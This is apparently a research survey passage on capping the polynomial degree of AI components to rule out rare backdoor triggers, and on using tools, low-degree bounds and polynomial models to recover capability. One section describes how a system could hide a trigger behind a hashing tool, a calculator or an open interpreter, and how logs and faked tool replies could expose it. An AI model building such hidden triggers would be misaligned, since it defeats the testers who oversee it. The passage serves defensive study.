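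Copying has to be exact, because one wrong character makes a genuine file fail the check. With one error per 1,000 characters, about 6% of copied hashes would be wrong. If the component keeps track of its position, copying has only degree 1 in characters. If it finds its place by matching what it has just written, matching only the last character isn't enough, because each of the sixteen possible characters appears about four times in a typical hash. Matching the last four is usually enough, since about 97% of hashes have no repeated four-character string. Each term then compares four pairs of characters and reads the next character, which gives degree 9.

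Comparing two hashes is the hardest part, with degree 512 if the inputs are bits or 128 if they are characters. If the component compared only the first eight characters, an unrelated file would pass about once in 4.3 billion times. But an attacker could keep altering a malicious file until those eight characters matched, which an ordinary computer can do within hours.

A tool can also do the comparison. The standard program sha256sum can read a file's name and expected hash, check the file against the hash, and print "OK" or "FAILED", so the component only has to read one word.

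*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) uses a similar division of labour to help small language models check solutions to mathematics problems. The model turns a solution's calculations into a program, an interpreter runs it, and the model reads from the output whether the solution passed. A model with 1 billion parameters got much worse at checking calculations as they involved more three-digit numbers, but using the interpreter removed most of this decline. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 1-billion-parameter model with these checks outperformed one with 8 billion, although the smaller model could generate several solutions and choose among them.

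Kang and colleagues also prove that a model checking whether a + b = c, for a and b below M, must store an amount of information about its training data that grows as M³, while a model with a tool need not store any. The M³ result treats each sum as a separate fact, though, and a model that had learned the rule for addition would need to store far less.

### What tools add

*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) had language models write their reasoning steps as programs and let Python compute the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it scored 15 percentage points higher than PaLM-540B, a much larger model that reasoned in text. The model still has to set up the problem correctly. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an interpreter will run a program even if it is wrong.

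Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove that tools let a model produce answers it would otherwise almost never produce. Their example is an idealised hash that gives each new input a random m-bit output. A model without the tool can only guess, and is right with probability 2^-m, which for 256 bits is less than one in 10^77. A real hash, however, has a known procedure that a model could in principle carry out in writing.

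The second argument is about length, and it applies to real tasks. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, but a model that wrote out each check would need many millions of tokens.

They tested this with Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of problems solved within one attempt and within 256. AIME is an American mathematics competition, and the 512 Omni-MATH problems are among the hardest in that collection.

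| Problems | One attempt, text only | One attempt, with Python | 256 attempts, text only | 256 attempts, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63% | 78% | 90% | 97% |
| AIME 2025 | 52% | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 51% | 68% | 82% |

Some of the difference may come from training. The model with Python had extra reinforcement learning, while the text-only model in this comparison seems to be the original Qwen3-8B.

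Python helped even on problems that Lin and Xu's rating scheme classed as poorly suited to computation. The gap on these problems was about 9 percentage points after 256 attempts. In one geometry problem, the model first worked out an equation that a certain kind of polygon must satisfy, then wrote a program that tested 10,000 pairs of numbers. But *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) found almost no benefit for geometry, the weakest of the four problem types it examined.

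Tools can also help a model handle longer problems than it saw in training. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained Mamba, a network with a fixed amount of memory, to add numbers of up to five digits. The tool only moved pointers along the text and reported the character under each one, so the model had to add the digits itself. After training on correct sequences of commands, the model added 1,000-digit numbers perfectly. A model trained to multiply numbers of up to ten digits by one- or two-digit numbers also succeeded at 1,000 digits. Results were weaker on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the best of ten models trained on up to eight discs solved 49% of puzzles with twelve discs.

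These results fit a capped component well, because each step of long addition involves only two digits and a carry. However, the researchers supplied the right commands during training, and transformers trained on the same data did not generalize to adding much longer numbers.

A model can also use external tools to store facts. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat et al., 2025) proves that the number of facts a model can memorise is limited by its number of parameters, while a model of fixed size can look up any number of facts in a database. In a talk about this work, Odonnat (2026) reported that small models with database access memorised facts at first and learned to write general queries only once the dataset was large enough. When larger models memorised up to 50,000 new facts, they did worse on an unrelated test of everyday reasoning,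 while models that learned to query a database did not.

Looking up a fact already has low degree, so moving facts to an external database saves storage in the network rather than lowering the degree. It could also help testers, because a database entry is easier to read than a fact spread across a network's weights.

Current models also gain from tools on difficult general questions. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 rose from 42.7% to 60.0%, according to DeepSeek's own figures, as listed in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. Claude's tools included web search and code execution, and DeepSeek did not specify its tools, so exact computation may account for only a small part of either gain.

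### The combined system can have a trigger

The main objection to this proposal is that capping the degree of the learned component does not cap the degree of the whole system. Suppose the component sends every message to a tool that hashes it and compares the result with a stored value, and the component does something harmful if the tool prints "OK". The component's reaction has degree 1 in the tool's reply, but the whole system has a rare trigger. As with the network that recognises a phrase by its MD5 hash, finding the stored hash would not reveal the triggering message.

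The comparison tool makes this easier, but removing it would not solve the problem. A component capped at degree 10 in characters could read the hash directly and react only if ten of the hash's characters had particular values. That would happen for about one message in 1.1 trillion.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that the high-degree computation now happens in an ordinary program. Programmers can read a hashing tool's code, test it against published examples, limit what it accepts, and record every call. In the example above, the component has to write the stored hash into each call, so the log would contain a 64-character value that appears nowhere in the conversation.

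A tester can also fake the tool's replies, just as they can write the earlier steps of a chain of thought by hand. The tester sends an ordinary message, inserts "OK" as the reply and watches what the component does. If the tool has two possible replies, trying both only doubles the number of tests. This treats the reply as one more input to the component, and the 2^-d guarantee covers that input too.

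### A fixed list or an open interpreter

This reply is much weaker if the tool is a general interpreter, because the component's output can then be any program. A component of degree 0 produces the same text for every prompt. If that text is a program that reads the prompt, the system can compute anything the program can, including a rare trigger. Even a cap of degree 0 on the component would then place no limit on the system.

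Reviewers could read each program before it runs, but Christiano and colleagues' result on backdoors suggests that no efficient method can catch every trigger in arbitrary programs, if standard-looking cryptographic assumptions hold. Reviewers could instead reject any program they don't fully understand, though they would also reject some useful ones.

A fixed list of tools is easier to check, but it needs other limits too. Malach and colleagues prove that a tool for reading and writing one memory cell at a time lets a system carry out any computation, even if its learned part only matches strings against its training data. Even a calculator can test for a trigger, by multiplying the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 that single out one string. To do this, the component would have to copy the bits of the message into a formula, which would look odd in the log.

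Limiting the number of calls makes a fixed list of tools more useful to a tester. With 20 tools and at most three calls per task, there are 8,420 possible sequences. A team could consider what each sequence might do, though it could not try every possible argument.

| | Fixed list of tools | Open interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| What the system can compute | Combinations of the listed functions, within the limit on calls | Anything a program can do in the time allowed |
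| What reviewers must read | Each tool once, then the arguments in the log | A new program for each call |
| Where a trigger could hide | In unusual arguments or in reactions to rare replies | Anywhere in a program |
| Handling an unforeseen task | Someone may have to add a tool | The model can write what it needs |

The list of tools can't grow indefinitely to cover unforeseen tasks. *Chain-of-Tools* (2025) tested models on choosing from up to 999 tools and notes that a longer list is more likely to contain tools that are easy to confuse.

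Most of the evidence that tools improve reasoning comes from open interpreters. Gao and colleagues, Lin and Xu, and Kang and colleagues let the model write programs. A calculator and a cryptographic library would cover the file check, but they could not easily replace the program that tested 10,000 pairs in the polygon problem. A developer who allows only a fixed list of tools may therefore lose much of the benefit that makes a capped component competitive.

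### Cost and speed

Long exact computations take far less compute with a tool than with written reasoning. MD5 processes data in 64-byte blocks, so hashing a one-megabyte file step by step, as Pai and Xian's model did with short strings, would take about 3 million operations. At that model's accuracy, the first mistake would come after about 400 operations on average. A laptop can hash the file in a few milliseconds.

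More tool calls don't always improve accuracy. When Lin and Xu changed their training to encourage earlier use of Python, the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 did not change significantly. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* warns that calls can also interrupt a model's reasoning and make training unstable, although it found that reasoning with code was usually shorter.

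The delay from calling a tool matters more when exact work is frequent. A language model compares names, numbers and earlier phrases throughout an ordinary answer. If it used a tool for one comparison per token, and each call took 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would take 50 seconds longer. Tools are therefore practical for hashes, signatures and long calculations, but the model has to do most routine matching itself.

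## How much high-degree structure capable models carry, and what a cap costs

A model that uses tools for hashes and long sums still has to match names, numbers and phrases itself, in single passes through its network. Some researchers have estimated how much high-degree weight trained language models carry, and others have built models from low-degree parts and compared them with ordinary ones.

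### Bounds for four language models

The most direct estimates are the bounds in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, which rely on the fact that noise with correlation ρ multiplies the contribution of a degree-k term by ρ^k. Suppose we scale the outputs so that the total weight is 1, and the stability (the average product of the clean and noisy outputs) is at least 1 - δ. Let W be the weight at degree T or above. Terms below degree T contribute at most 1 - W to the stability, and the rest contribute at most ρ^T × W. Hence

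1 - δ ≤ (1 - W) + ρ^T × W,

which rearranges to W ≤ δ/(1 - ρ^T). With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, for example, at most 1.3% of the weight lies at degree 15 or above.

The paper's main text appears to contain a sign error. For at most a share ε of the weight to lie above the threshold T, the bound requires T to be at least log(1 - δ/ε)/log ρ. The main text has log(1/ρ) in the denominator, which makes the threshold negative. The appendix gives the correct formula, so the mistake doesn't undermine the method.

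The paper gives these bounds on the weight at degree 15 or above for inputs of 256 tokens:

| Model | Bound from noise stability | Bound from average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

The caption labels these figures as percentages, but the lemma behind them uses fractions. The stability bounds run from 0.05% to 2% if the figures are fractions, and would be a hundred times smaller if they are percentages. The paper doesn't give the value of ρ or the input distribution for these figures.

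The total weight includes the constant term, which reflects only the model's average output. Setting T = 1 in the same inequality bounds the combined weight at all degrees above 0, and this bound is always less than 15 times the one for T = 15. So less than 1% of GPT-2's weight depends on the input, and less than 30% of the weight of the other three models does. The high-degree terms are a small share of the total weight, but they could be a much larger share of the part that varies with the input, and the measurements don't show how large.

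Five to ten tokens each carried at least a tenth of the total influence, but only the lower figure is informative. Influences add up to the total, so no more than ten tokens could meet that threshold. The paper measured influence by how fast the output changes when a token's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it inside the network) changes slightly. Replacing a whole word is a bigger change and could have effects that this measure misses.

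### Hiding words in a single prompt

*SPEX* (2025) applies the Fourier expansion to one prompt at a time. The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" has six words, so there are 64 ways to choose which words to mask. The method treats the model's output as a function of which words are masked and looks for the largest coefficients. The paper reports that for neural networks these functions are low-degree and sparse, meaning that most coefficients are close to zero. *ProxySPEX* (2025), a version of the method that requires less computation, cites several earlier studies in which a sparse, low-degree approximation explained a high share of the variance.

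These results concern real prompts rather than random bits, so they are more relevant to useful work. But each expansion covers only one prompt and its masked versions, and most masks hide about half the words. If the prompt contained a 20-word trigger, the whole trigger would remain visible in only about one mask in a million. A low-degree approximation could then explain nearly all the variance while missing the trigger's effect.

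### Training for stability

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* also describes a regulariser, an extra term in the training objective that rewards the model for making similar predictions on each training sequence and on a noisy copy with random tokens replaced. This discourages high-degree terms without forbidding them.

The regulariser sped up training on three tasks, but the headline figures of 35% and 75% aren't directly comparable, because the first is an increase in speed and the second is a reduction in iterations. On addition modulo 113 (finding the remainder after dividing a sum by 113), the model needed about 3,300 iterations instead of 4,500, which is 36% faster, or 27% fewer iterations. The speed-up was about 35% on noisy parities of two or three secret bits. On next-word prediction, the model reached 70% accuracy on held-out text after 1,000 iterations instead of 4,000, which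 is four times as fast, or 75% fewer iterations.

Each iteration also takes more compute, because the model has to process the noisy copy. If this adds a third to the compute per iteration, the saving on modular addition almost disappears, but the saving on next-word prediction remains large. That language model was tiny, though, with four layers, 30 numbers per position and a vocabulary of 500 words, and it was trained on 1,000 examples.

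The parity experiment suggests how rewarding stability more strongly could do harm. With ordinary training, the network's noise stability started high and fell towards the parity's low value before its error on new data dropped. A large enough reward for stability would presumably stop the network from learning the parity at all. No reward of this kind would do much against a rare trigger, because such a trigger hardly changes average stability.

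### Replacing neurons with quadratics

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) starts with a trained network with one hidden layer and finds the polynomial that best matches it. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the averages needed for the best linear or quadratic fit have exact formulas, so they don't need to be estimated from samples.

Belrose and Rigg tested this on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Its neurons were ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Quadratics explained over 95% of the variance in the network's outputs on artificial images drawn from a mixture of normal distributions that imitates the digits. The exact formula for this mixture required too much computation, so they used a simpler distribution and then adjusted the quadratic by gradient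 descent.

A single ReLU neuron shows why such a high figure is easy to reach. If its input x follows a standard normal distribution, the best straight line explains 73% of the variance in its output. The best quadratic, roughly 0.2 + 0.5x + 0.2x², explains 97%. But the neuron outputs 0 for any negative x, while the quadratic gives 1.4 when x is -4 and about 15 when x is -10. Only about one input in 30,000 falls below -4, so these errors barely affect the variance explained.

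The simple part of the network did matter for ordinary digits. Belrose and Rigg's linear approximation used ten directions in the images. When they removed the four most important directions from the images, the original network's accuracy fell below 50%. When they removed all ten, its accuracy fell close to chance, although people could still read the digits.

The quadratic result doesn't carry over directly to a deep language model, because an error in one layer would change the inputs to the next. A stack of good quadratic approximations, one per layer, could therefore approximate the whole network poorly. The stack could also have a high degree, because composing polynomials multiplies their degrees.

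### Language models built from products

A developer can avoid approximation errors by building the model from polynomials. In a bilinear layer, each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them, so its output has degree 2 in those inputs. Many current transformers use a gated layer, which does the same but first passes one of the sums through a nonlinear function. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) points out that without this function, the layer is exactly a tensor, in this case a table with a weight for each combination of an output and a pair of inputs.

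Removing the nonlinear function seems to hurt performance little. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* reports competitive performance without it. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* also replaces the softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Among language models with 500 million parameters trained on web text, the polynomial version needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same loss. Because of several caveats, the author estimates a range from 15% worse to 10% better.

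The largest polynomial language models in this literature come from work on privacy. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it, but the server can essentially only add and multiply, so the model has to be a polynomial. *Power-Softmax* (2024) describes polynomial models with about 1.4 billion parameters and reports that its replacement for attention performs comparably to the original.

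None of these models has a low total degree. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that raise their values to a fixed power between layers. If that power is two, a network with 13 layers has degree 4,096. The small loss in the 500-million-parameter experiment therefore comes from using polynomial layers, which is a much weaker restriction than a cap on total degree.

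High total degree also limits term-by-term analysis of these models. With 1,000 inputs, even three bilinear layers allow more than 10^19 different products. According to a comment on the tensor-transformer post, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried in 2022 to interpret ordinary networks by separating terms of different orders. The commenter says this failed because the number of terms grew exponentially, and would fail for tensor transformers for the same reason.

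### Where pairs of features are enough

Additive models cap the degree of interaction because their output is a sum of functions that each read only a few features. A model limited to pairs, for example, cannot use a three-way interaction. In *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials*, Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan (2022) developed a version called SPAM that can handle very many features. It works because squaring a weighted sum produces every pairwise product at once, and cubing it produces every three-way product. One of their datasets has 146,016 features and so about 10.7 billion pairs, but the model doesn't need a separate weight for each pair.

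The table shows the share of correct answers on four classification tasks, using the best additive model at each order:

| Task | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to triples | Unrestricted neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of newsgroup posts | 82.4% | 84.7% | 85.2% | 84.9% |
| Bird species (CUB) | 76.3% | 77.9% | 77.5% | 76.8% |
| Wildlife photographs (iNat) | 41.9% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 45.8% |
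| Type of forest cover | 73.9% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 96.9% |

On the first three tasks, models limited to pairwise interactions match or very nearly match an unrestricted network. The limit can even improve a model, because it leaves fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. But for the photographs, the models' inputs were concepts recognised by another network, and those concepts could depend on interactions of any degree among the pixels.

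A low cap does greatly increase the error rate on one of the four tasks, predicting forest cover. The data describe patches of land with 54 features, and the unrestricted network misclassifies 3% of the patches. Limiting interactions to three features raises the error rate to 11%, and limiting them to two raises it to 22%. This is an ordinary task that involves no cryptography or long deduction.

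Degree may not explain the whole gap. SPAM also limits how many weighted sums it raises to each power, which can exclude some low-degree polynomials. XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, is unrestricted but also fell short of the neural network, scoring 88.6% on the same task. The comparison is from 2022, and none of its tasks requires a model to write anything.

### Pushing networks towards low or high order

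In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) changed which interactions a network uses without changing its architecture. They measured how much the effect of one part of an input, such as a patch of an image, depends on whether a second part is visible. The order of this interaction is the number of parts besides these two that are visible during the measurement.

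Order in this sense differs from degree. A product of two inputs contributes equally at every order. A product of five inputs contributes to the interaction between two of them only when the other three are also visible, which is more likely at high order. Suppressing high-order interactions therefore discourages high-degree terms, but it also affects products of just two inputs.

In networks for images, text, tables and three-dimensional shapes, Deng and colleagues found strong interactions at low and high orders and weak ones in between. They argue that this happens because there are many more ways to show half of an image than to show almost none or almost all of it, so the training signals from these different views largely cancel at middle orders.

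To make a low-order network, they added a training penalty for making confident predictions from the change in output as more of the input becomes visible, when most of it is visible already. A similar penalty at the other end of the range produced high-order networks. The results for VGG-16, an image classifier, on a collection called Tiny ImageNet were:

| Network | Training loss | Gap between training and test loss |
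|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 0.226 | 1.75 |
| Normal | 0.006 | 2.98 |
| High-order | 0.011 | 3.35 |

The low-order network fits its training data worse but has a lower test loss, about 2.0 compared with 3.0 for the normal network (adding the two columns). It also had the lower test loss in the other three comparisons of this kind. This doesn't mean it gave many more right answers, since overconfidence also raises loss. In the experiments on tabular data, all the networks had similar final test accuracy.

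Low-order networks also resisted attack better. When Deng and colleagues made small changes to census records to mislead an eight-layer network, the low-order version still classified 45% correctly, compared with 39% for the normal version and 2% for the high-order one. On a second dataset, the figures were 29%, 26% and 21%. Resistance to small changes is useful for safety, but it is not the same as having no rare trigger.

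The drawback was that the low-order image networks made little use of a picture's overall layout. They did at least as well with random patches missing as with only the edges missing, even though random gaps break up the object in the middle. A normal network did better with the middle intact. This may hardly matter for recognising a frog, but the meaning of a diagram or a page of code often depends on its arrangement.

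### What an average leaves out

A model can lose the ability to do exact work while explained variance and average loss barely change. Suppose a language model is writing a program, and its score for each candidate token has an ordinary part with variance 1. On 1% of tokens, the score must also include an exact correction of size 2, perhaps to choose between two variable names that differ by one character. If the two parts are independent, the correction adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 4, or about 0.04, to the variance. A low-degree approximation that drops the correction still explains 96% of the total variance.

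But about 95% of 300-token programs contain at least one of these tokens, and one wrong name can stop a program from running. The approximation could therefore explain a very high share of the variance and still break most of the programs.

Average loss can hide the same failure. Suppose a restriction on the model lowers the probability of the right token from 99% to 50%, but only on 1% of tokens. The average loss rises by about 0.007, or roughly a quarter of one per cent for a model with a loss of 3. A small change elsewhere in training could easily mask that increase, yet a program with three such tokens would now be correct at most one time in eight.

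Losing the share that a low-degree approximation misses can also be harmless. Dubey and colleagues' model performed almost as well on the newsgroup posts without interactions among three or more features. Whether a loss matters depends on the task, so a fair test of a capped model would count working programs, valid proofs and correct names, and report those counts separately from the average.

### The experiment that is missing

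No one seems to have published a language model near the frontier that was trained under a cap on total degree. The polynomial language models come closest, but they are far smaller than frontier systems and their degree grows with every layer. The additive models have a true cap, but they do much simpler tasks. So nobody can yet quantify how much performance a capable general-purpose system would lose under a cap.

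A direct test would have to limit the number of successive multiplications between the input and the output. A model with four successive layers of pairwise products has degree at most 16 in its input features, however wide the layers are. Comparing it with an ordinary model of the same depth would show how much performance it loses by using only products, and comparing it with a deeper polynomial model trained with the same amount of compute would show how much it loses from the degree cap itself.

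The researchers would also have to run each model with and without written steps and tools, because those are supposed to make up for what the cap removes. They would need to test several model sizes, since a gap at 500 million parameters could grow or shrink in a larger model.
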